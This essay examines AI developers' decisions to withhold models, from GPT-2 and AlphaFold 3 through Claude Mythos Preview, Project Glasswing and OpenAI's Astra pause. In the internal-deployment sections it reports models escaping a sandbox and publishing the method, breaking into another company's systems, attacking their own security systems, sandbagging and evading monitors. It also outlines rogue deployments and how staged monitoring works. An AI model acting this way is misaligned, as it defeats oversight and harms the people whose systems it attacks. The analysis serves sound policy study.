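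The fear of impersonation was therefore correct, but Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI could do little to prevent it by withholding their own models. Publishing weights in 2023 would still have added some risk, because ElevenLabs could close the accounts of people who broke its rules, and developers can't cut off people who have downloaded a model. That added risk has since shrunk, because in January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-TTS, which can copy a voice from three seconds of audio. OpenAI now offers custom voices to approved customers, who must supply a recording of the speaker's consent. This protects people from misuse of OpenAI's service, but not from someone who downloads a different model.

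### Early chatbots

Google described its Meena chatbot in January 2020 but did not publish the weights, citing problems with safety and bias. Three months later, Facebook released its BlenderBot chatbot for anyone to download. In Facebook's tests, 75% of evaluators preferred BlenderBot to Meena for a long conversation, but few members of the public used it because they had to install and run it themselves.

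In 2021 Google announced a better chatbot, LaMDA, and also kept it from the public. Two of the engineers behind this work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left and founded Character.AI, which released its chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT two months later. It was free and simple to use, and reached an estimated 100 million users within about two months. Google then hurried to release Bard, which first ran on a version of LaMDA.

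Google's caution gave rivals time to take the lead and did not keep chatbots from doing harm. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to his death. The company and Google, which had rehired Character.AI's founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle the case. But Google might have avoided greater harm by waiting, since far more people would have used a Google chatbot in 2021.

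Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, because it feared that a release would push rivals to move faster. The release of ChatGPT led them to speed up anyway. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when the model was no longer far ahead of what the public could use. If Claude had come out first, rivals might have sped up a few months earlier. Whether that delay was worth the customers Anthropic lost depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time.

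### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Google DeepMind described it in *Nature* in May 2024 but did not publish the code. Instead, the company offered a free website for non-commercial research, with a daily limit and a restricted choice of molecules. Hundreds of scientists protested that they could not check or build on the work.

Safety was only one of DeepMind's reasons for restricting access to AlphaFold 3. The company had consulted more than 50 specialists, including biosecurity experts, but its sister company Isomorphic Labs was also using the model to develop drugs, and a DeepMind executive said the company had to avoid undermining that business. When a developer has both motives, outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the restriction is due to risk.

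Within days of the protests, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months. It did so that November and made the weights available to academics who applied. By then Baidu and the startup Chai Discovery had published similar models. Researchers at MIT soon released another, Boltz-1, which companies could also use freely. The restriction therefore delayed access for most scientists by a few months. Nobody has publicly linked these models to a biological attack, but such attacks are so rare that the lack of a known link is weak evidence about the risk.

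### OpenAI's two delays in 2025

Deep research is an AI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in February 2025 but kept the model out of its API, where customers could have automated its use, while the company reconsidered how to assess the risk of persuasion. OpenAI thought the model was too slow and expensive for mass disinformation. Programmers at Hugging Face built a rough open copy in a day, although it relied on another OpenAI model and scored 55% on a test where deep research scored 67%.

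In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks its safety policy tracked and said it would handle the problem through its rules for users. It opened deep research models to API customers in June. The policy change makes it hard to know whether OpenAI had learned that the danger was small or had only decided to manage it differently.

The delay of the open-weight model had a clearer purpose. On July 11, Sam Altman postponed the release so that OpenAI could run more safety tests, noting that published weights can't be taken back. In testing, OpenAI trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Even that version was weaker than o3, a model OpenAI already offered, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI published the weights less than four weeks after the postponement. The short wait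 was useful because it kept the choice open while OpenAI ran tests that could have changed its decision.

### Judging a harm that did not happen

People often cite GPT-2 as proof that warnings about AI are exaggerated, because no disaster followed its release. A supporter of withholding could answer that OpenAI's caution prevented one. Both sides would have predicted no harm while OpenAI held the model back, so events after similar models became available are more informative.

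| Explanation | While the developer withholds the model | After anyone can use an equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The model was never dangerous | No harm | No harm |
| Withholding prevented the harm | No harm | Harm begins |
| The delay gave people time to prepare | No harm | Little harm |
| Attackers already had other tools | Harm | Little change |

Voice cloning fits the last row. GPT-2 does not fit the second, because people could download a full-sized copy from August 2019 and the widespread misuse that some feared still did not occur. It is more likely that the model was not very dangerous than that the delay gave people time to prepare. In November, OpenAI's detector was still too inaccurate to use alone, and Clark's account suggests that misuse required better models and simpler interfaces. However, this evidence would not reveal hidden use by governments.

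To separate the explanations properly, we would need to compare similar groups who got access at different times. Suppose a company launches a voice-cloning tool in Spanish in January and in Polish in July. By June, monthly reports of fraud with cloned voices have risen from 10 to 18 per million Spanish speakers, and from 10 to 12 per million Polish speakers. The increase of 2 among Polish speakers is due to other tools and better reporting. If reports in both languages would otherwise have risen by the same amount, the Spanish launch added about 6 reports per million a month.

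If the company had withheld the tool, the amount of that fraud it prevented would still have depended on how soon a rival launched an equally capable one.

Researchers could instead vary the defences to find out whether preparation helped. For example, half the banks in a study could stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity before the tool came out. If those banks lost less money than the others, the warning would have been useful even if total fraud stayed low.

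None of the developers in these cases arranged such a comparison, and most released their systems to everyone at once or not at all. They also seldom said how much harm they expected, or by when. OpenAI's warning that people could use GPT-2 to write fake reviews or news would be true if one person did it once. If OpenAI had predicted that at least 1% of new reviews on a particular website would be machine-written within six months of a full release, it could have tested the prediction by checking a sample.

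## Why were models with strong hacking skills held back in 2026?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. The model was so good at breaking into software that the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. No other company offered a model as good at hacking, so withholding Mythos Preview could have a larger effect than withholding voice-cloning models, which Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had done when people could already buy an equivalent.

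### What Mythos Preview could do

A hacker first has to find a flaw in a program, which security researchers call vulnerability discovery. The hacker then has to work out how to use the flaw to crash the program or take over the computer, which researchers call exploit development.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. The 1,000 runs that found this flaw and several others cost about $20,000, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

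The improvement in exploit development was even more striking. In a test on the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 72% of attempts, compared with under 1% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model. But the test covered only one of Firefox's layers of defence, so these exploits would not have taken over a real user's computer. Most also relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed.

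The British government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

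Nobody defended the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Why Anthropic did not release it

In the system card, which describes the model's tests and behaviour, Anthropic said it withheld the model because of its "large increase in capabilities". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, so the decision was a judgement about this particular model.

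Anthropic mainly worried that criminals and hostile governments would use the model for cyberattacks. The company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block these uses. Such safeguards are unusually hard to build in security because an engineer checking whether a flaw is real may ask for the same exploit as an attacker.

The company also worried about accidents. During one test, researchers asked an early version to break out of a sealed environment and send one of them a message. It succeeded, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Anthropic urged the organisations that received the model not to use it where reckless actions could do lasting harm. Vetting users does not make a model less reckless, but security specialists are more likely than ordinary customers to contain the model.

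### The defenders-first argument

Anthropic's case for giving the model to defenders first has four steps.

1. Attackers and defenders gain the same tool. A model that can find a flaw for a thief can also find it for the company that wants to repair it.
2. Defenders need more time. An attacker can use a flaw immediately, but a defender has to confirm it, write a repair and get people to install it.
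3. Other developers will catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and some might release them without safeguards.
4. Defenders should therefore get the model first, starting with those whose software the most people rely on.

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

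On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are in more than 15 countries and include suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Project Glasswing resembles the earlier example in which power companies got the software model four months early, just long enough to finish their repairs. Its value also depends on how long the defenders' head start lasts and how much they can repair in that time.

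### How long did the lead last?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But they were also spending far more on the search, partly because of Anthropic's free credits, and might have found many of the same flaws with an older model. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more minor flaw.

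Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this area came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. The first step of the defenders-first argument is therefore sound, but most defenders could have begun much of the work with models already on sale. Attackers gained more from Mythos Preview because the sharp improvement was in exploit development. This strengthens the case for keeping the model from attackers but weakens the claim that defenders needed it.

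Rivals caught up quickly. In June the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry considered GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it would recommend for near-frontier security work. Hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy it was to get around the model's refusals. Graphistry also suggested that Z.ai might have distilled the model from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. If so, withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented this, because Z.ai copied other models.

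In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known flaws in real software. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in April. These scores are less informative than they seem because the best models are close to the highest possible score. On ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit development, GLM-5.3 still trailed the best American models.

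Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners for two weeks and then published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download a model that matched Mythos Preview on at least one test. The third step of Anthropic's argument was correct, though its estimate of 6 to 12 months was, if anything, too long.

### When repairs are the bottleneck

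Defenders quickly found more flaws than they could repair. By May 22, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic had reported 530 of these to open-source projects, which had repaired 75 of them, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

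Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The table gives the position on November 2.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models, many of them unchecked | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those companies | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, more than half without a review | 5,087 |
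| Repaired, by Anthropic's count | 629 |

An outside count by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck looks even worse. He went through Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual flaws, and found 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his conclusion that the project was "overwhelming" maintainers with "underwhelming findings".

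Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while the ledger lists only 217 as "fixed". Maintainers have repaired about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them by the first count and about 4% by the second. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain the sharp tone but does not make the numbers wrong.

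Neither count includes the flaws that Anthropic's partners repaired in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. The dashboard therefore covers little of the repair work at the companies with the most engineers. Businesses also used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic explains that these businesses were repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

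For open-source projects, the backlog is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count of repaired flaws was 421 in early September. The count had risen by 208 in about two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that rate, maintainers would need more than three years to repair the other 4,458 reported flaws. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the reports are recent and some do not describe real flaws, but it is far longer than the five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

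A head start doesn't increase the number of repairs when maintainers already know of more flaws than they can fix in that time. Suppose the volunteers behind a file-compression program can repair 20 flaws a month and already have a list of 200 from older tools. A new model finds 1,000 more. During a four-month head start, the volunteers repair 80 flaws, the same number they would have repaired without it.

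Even if the volunteer maintainers repair flaws slowly, the head start can improve their security, but only if the model identifies the worst flaws and they repair those first. If ten of the 1,200 would let an attacker take over a computer, and the model identifies those ten, the volunteers can repair them all in two weeks.

The evidence that Claude helps them do this is mixed. Claude found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The library's developers have fixed it. But of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. With so many flaws rated serious, Claude's ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which to fix first.

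False alarms also take up time that maintainers could spend on repairs. In the autumn, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not security flaws, six were minor and nine were still undecided in early November. Anthropic had moved towards sending unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but people could review only about 6,000.

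If repairs are the bottleneck, funding repairs should help more than finding more flaws. Anthropic's $4 million in donations was small compared with its $100 million in free credits. The company now includes a suggested repair with its reports where possible.

Models may also be able to do more of the repairs, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview this way. But in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six difficult flaws and found that the models rarely repaired one completely. The models often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw and left others open, or changed how the program worked. Six hard cases can't show how well models handle ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, an engineer has to check a repair before millions of people install it.

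### Keeping the flaws secret

Anthropic withheld details of the flaws as well as the model. Until November, its policy was to give developers 90 days to repair a flaw before Anthropic published the details. The delay works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted two duplicates in the ledger in early September and 1,670 two months later. Garrity had warned that the longer Anthropic withheld its findings, the more likely someone else was to find the same flaws first. That person could be an attacker or another defender, and in the second case Anthropic's report adds nothing.

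Anthropic agrees in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that a flaw no longer stays private for months. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, with exceptions for software that takes longer to fix. Publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers who have not found it. But if attackers' models would find it anyway, keeping it secret does little to protect users and leaves them without a warning.

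Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. However, Anthropic usually keeps a flaw's details private until developers have repaired it or the deadline has passed. Successful defence would also lead to few attacks, so we can't tell from this figure whether Project Glasswing prevented any.

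### How the withholding ended

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted users. A US government order suspended access to both later that month, and Anthropic restored it after the government relented.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, or tries to distil the model, Fable 5 passes the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete these high-risk requests. Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards for Mythos 5 so that defenders could use the model's full skill.

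When a filter wrongly flags a request, passing it to a weaker model harms the user less than refusing it. Suppose a wrong refusal costs an innocent user $10 in lost work, and getting the weaker model's answer instead costs them $2. The developer can then wrongly flag five times as many requests for the same total cost, so it can use a stricter filter. A student whose question about a crashing program looks suspicious still gets an answer, probably a good one.

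But Fable 5 still has the full hacking skill, and attackers can try to get past the filter, for example by splitting an attack into requests that each look harmless. Because Anthropic hosts the model, it can watch for this and close accounts, which it could not do if the weights were open.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The new safeguards may have been nearly finished by then, but outsiders had little time to check them.

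The release also reduced what people lost because of the restriction. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, so when Anthropic restricted it in April, it withheld the model's help with science and office work along with its hacking skill. Most people lost only the difference between Mythos Preview and the models they could already use, for nine weeks. They might still be without that help if Anthropic had waited until it could release every capability safely.

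### OpenAI's restricted models

OpenAI took a different approach in April. GPT-5.4 was already public, with safeguards that made it refuse many security requests. OpenAI trained a version called GPT-5.4-Cyber to refuse less, and offered it to security professionals who had verified their identity. It also limited GPT-Rosalind, a new model for biology and drug discovery, to approved organisations.

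| Model | Who could use it | What the developer withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | The whole model, from everyone else |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | Verified security professionals | The version with fewer refusals |
| GPT-Rosalind | Approved life-science organisations | The specialised model |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | The strongest answers on some risky topics |
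| Claude Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted users | The version with fewer safeguards |
| GLM-5.3 | Security partners, then anyone | The weights, for two weeks |

With GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI restricted permission to use a skill rather than the whole model, as Anthropic would do in June. It could also vet far more people because GPT-5.4 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so each vetting mistake would do less harm.

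Suppose one in 1,000 approved users is an attacker. A programme with 50 users then has about a 5% chance of including at least one attacker, while a programme with 5,000 has a more than 99% chance. A wide programme can reach the volunteers who maintain small projects, but it has to rely on monitoring as well as vetting.

The defenders-first argument is weaker for a biology model such as GPT-Rosalind. Developers can often fix a software flaw in weeks and send the fix to every user. A new vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute, so a few months' head start might prevent much less harm. Restricting a biology model can still be right, but mainly because it keeps the model from attackers and lets researchers benefit from it.

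### Who decides who is protected?

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the Glasswing partners as an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and noted that OpenAI was not among them. Anthropic chose the partners itself, without a public mandate, and companies with access could repair their products months before competitors that lacked it.

Anthropic had a reasonable basis for its choices, because repairing an operating system protects everyone who uses it. A government could have made these choices instead, but it might have favoured its own agencies. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects. Until one exists, a developer could at least publish its criteria and let organisations appeal.

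Many defenders had no access in the meantime. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best security tools. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, or at most one in a thousand of that group. All the launch partners were American, although the software they repaired is used around the world.

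Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers could now run a powerful open-weight model in secret, while defenders without special permission could not use the best model. Z.ai drew the same contrast when it launched GLM-5.3. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, it argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

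This objection has grown stronger as rivals have caught up. In April, releasing Mythos Preview to everyone would have given both attackers and defenders a new capability. By September, attackers could download a model with fairly similar abilities, so keeping Mythos Preview from a small hospital's security team prevented less harm. On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, in which security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its models. Scientists can apply to a similar programme for biology. Both programmes help only people who know about them, have time to apply and can prove who they are.

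Outside scientists also had trouble checking Anthropic's claims. In April, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who thought the model "smells overhyped" and objected that people could not evaluate it for themselves. The AI Security Institute's tests and the academic tests that Epoch AI used partly address this objection, though they support the claims about exploits better than the claims about finding flaws. But a few approved testers can't replace the thousands of researchers who examine a public model.

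### Safety, marketing or scarce chips?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and Garrity wondered whether Project Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign. As with GPT-2, the attention shows little about the developer's motives. The independent tests are more informative. They showed that the model was much better at exploits, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful even if it also enjoyed the attention.

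Understanding AI suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to offer Mythos Preview to everyone. Demand for Anthropic's models was growing so fast that the company had already limited use at busy times. A leaked draft of the announcement described the model as very expensive to run. Once their free credits ran out, the approved organisations paid five times as much for it as for Opus 4.6.

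Withholding the model may also have protected Anthropic's lead, since rivals learn from a release and can train their own models on the released model's outputs. But two competitors, Google and Microsoft, had access as Glasswing partners, though the program's terms allowed them to use the model only for security.

A chip shortage can't explain why Anthropic still restricts its Mythos models, though it may have influenced the decision in April. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Limiting Mythos 5.2 to vetted users therefore saves Anthropic little computing power. Mythos 5.2 also costs less than a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. The restriction makes sense mainly as a safety measure, though it also lets Anthropic decide which defenders get its best tools.

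## Does the risk remain when a model stays inside the company?

Withholding a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the developer still has the model and often keeps using it. The earlier calculations put the added risk of withholding the software model at zero, which is correct only if the company's own staff can't use it and nobody steals it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that frontier developers will be the first to use their most advanced systems. It found that governance of this internal deployment appeared to be absent, although some existing laws might cover it, depending on how courts interpret them.

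### What withholding does not prevent

Theft is the most direct way for a withheld model to reach criminals. Suppose there is a 1% chance this month that thieves will copy the model's weights and post them online, with 20 months left before a better model replaces it. Criminals could then run it without safeguards, and the expected harm would be at least as high as after a full release, which was $400 million a month, or $8 billion in total. One month's exposure to theft therefore has an expected cost of at least $80 million. The company would run nearly the same risk if it sold access to vetted users, since the weights would be on the same servers. The risk of theft is therefore a reason to guard the weights better or delay training the model, but only a weak reason to refuse customers.

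A model can also do harm when no one has stolen it and no customer uses it. Developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, and give them access to systems that outsiders cannot reach. An agent may be misaligned, meaning it acts against its developer's intentions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists eight ways Anthropic thinks a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, six of which require no customers. For example, the model could deliberately do poor safety research, hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models, or copy itself to computers outside the company.

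In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause catastrophic harm through internal use than through outside use. This judgement covered both flaws the company knew about and hidden ones that appear only in certain situations.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this risk in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very resistant to the companies' security and monitoring. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

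People inside a company may misuse a model too, and they sometimes face weaker safeguards than customers do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. During those eleven months, a contractor could have asked questions that the filters would have blocked for a customer.

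Withholding can also hide how fast a company is advancing. In the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic let METR review internal data and interview staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. Outsiders who saw only the released models would have had trouble working this out. They would also have less time to prepare for a model if they first heard about it when it was already doing much of a company's research.

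A company that keeps its best model to itself may gain power over everyone who lacks it. For example, if only one company had a model that could break into most well-protected computers, its executives could read their rivals' plans. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned in 2025 that companies may increasingly reduce outside access to gain a competitive advantage. Outsiders could think a company was doing this out of caution.

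The public gets some benefit from models it cannot use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and anyone can use the result. But the company chooses which problems an internal model works on and which answers to share.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and resumed each one after securing it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

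The company was also testing Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

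- find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and develop working exploits for them, at every level of severity
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal

Without waiting for proof, OpenAI stopped all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay.

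OpenAI first disclosed the two-week training pause publicly on August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the pause had ended. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, and it restarted the large run on August 28. That run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not delay the version that was nearly ready for sale.

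On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. The company initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to add more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme.

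### What the pause cost and achieved

OpenAI reported that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that ongoing monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The safety checks also sometimes interrupt customers' harmless work, including work unrelated to security.

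Much of that computing power goes into checking a model's behaviour in stages. Simple detectors inspect its internal activity as it produces each token, then pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine its actions and written reasoning. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. Staff were expected to stop the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. A fast agent could do a lot of damage in that hour. For the September release, OpenAI added monitors that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

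OpenAI's tests suggest that the additional safety work helped. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, the company gave models very difficult hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, which tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse every request, OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitors.

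Although Astra misbehaved less in the tests, it is harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to do deliberately poor work without getting caught, it was able to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text, but accepts that developers will need methods that do not rely on reading a model's reasoning.

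OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment test before its own staff can use it, and Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment. These checks come before the decision to release a model, early enough that the company can still keep a model that fails away from its code and research systems.

### Anthropic's Model 2

While OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, Anthropic was using a model it had no plans to sell. Anthropic disclosed this model as "Model 2" in its August risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic's staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by AI agents.

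Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but the improvement was smaller than the one that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview in April. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on an index of general ability, about a month's progress. Its advantage was greatest in the kind of work that could speed up AI development. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

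Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models that it routinely trains and tests without intending to release them. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons for keeping it internal, including that it was specialised for internal work, that it was dangerous, and that releasing it would have helped rivals move faster. No public evidence shows that safety was the deciding reason, so Model 2 is not a clear case of abstention.

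Keeping Model 2 from customers did little to reduce the risks of using it internally. For example, a flaw in a model that generates training data could affect later models. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in capability.

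Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice every problem. Its models had broken into real systems during tests, and the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

In August, OpenAI planned to sell Astra but had stopped some of its own work with it. Anthropic did not plan to sell Model 2 but used it heavily internally. Counting withheld models would make Anthropic look more cautious, even though OpenAI was doing more to limit internal use of its new model.

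### Should the strongest models stay inside?

By November, people at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest models in-house permanently. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. They reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had become hard or impossible to contain in some internal tests. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Because the sources were anonymous, it is hard to tell how widespread these fears were.

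Under one proposal, companies would use their strongest models to provide products for science and business without letting customers use the models directly. This would make misuse harder, but it would leave a few companies in control of the most advanced AI. It also would not solve the problem the employees described, because a model that its developer cannot contain during a test may be no easier to contain when it works on the developer's own code.

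An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. A developer that accepts this responsibility sometimes has to stop development before a model exists.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would do this for its next model. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

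Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Delaying the release of a finished model would not have achieved either goal.

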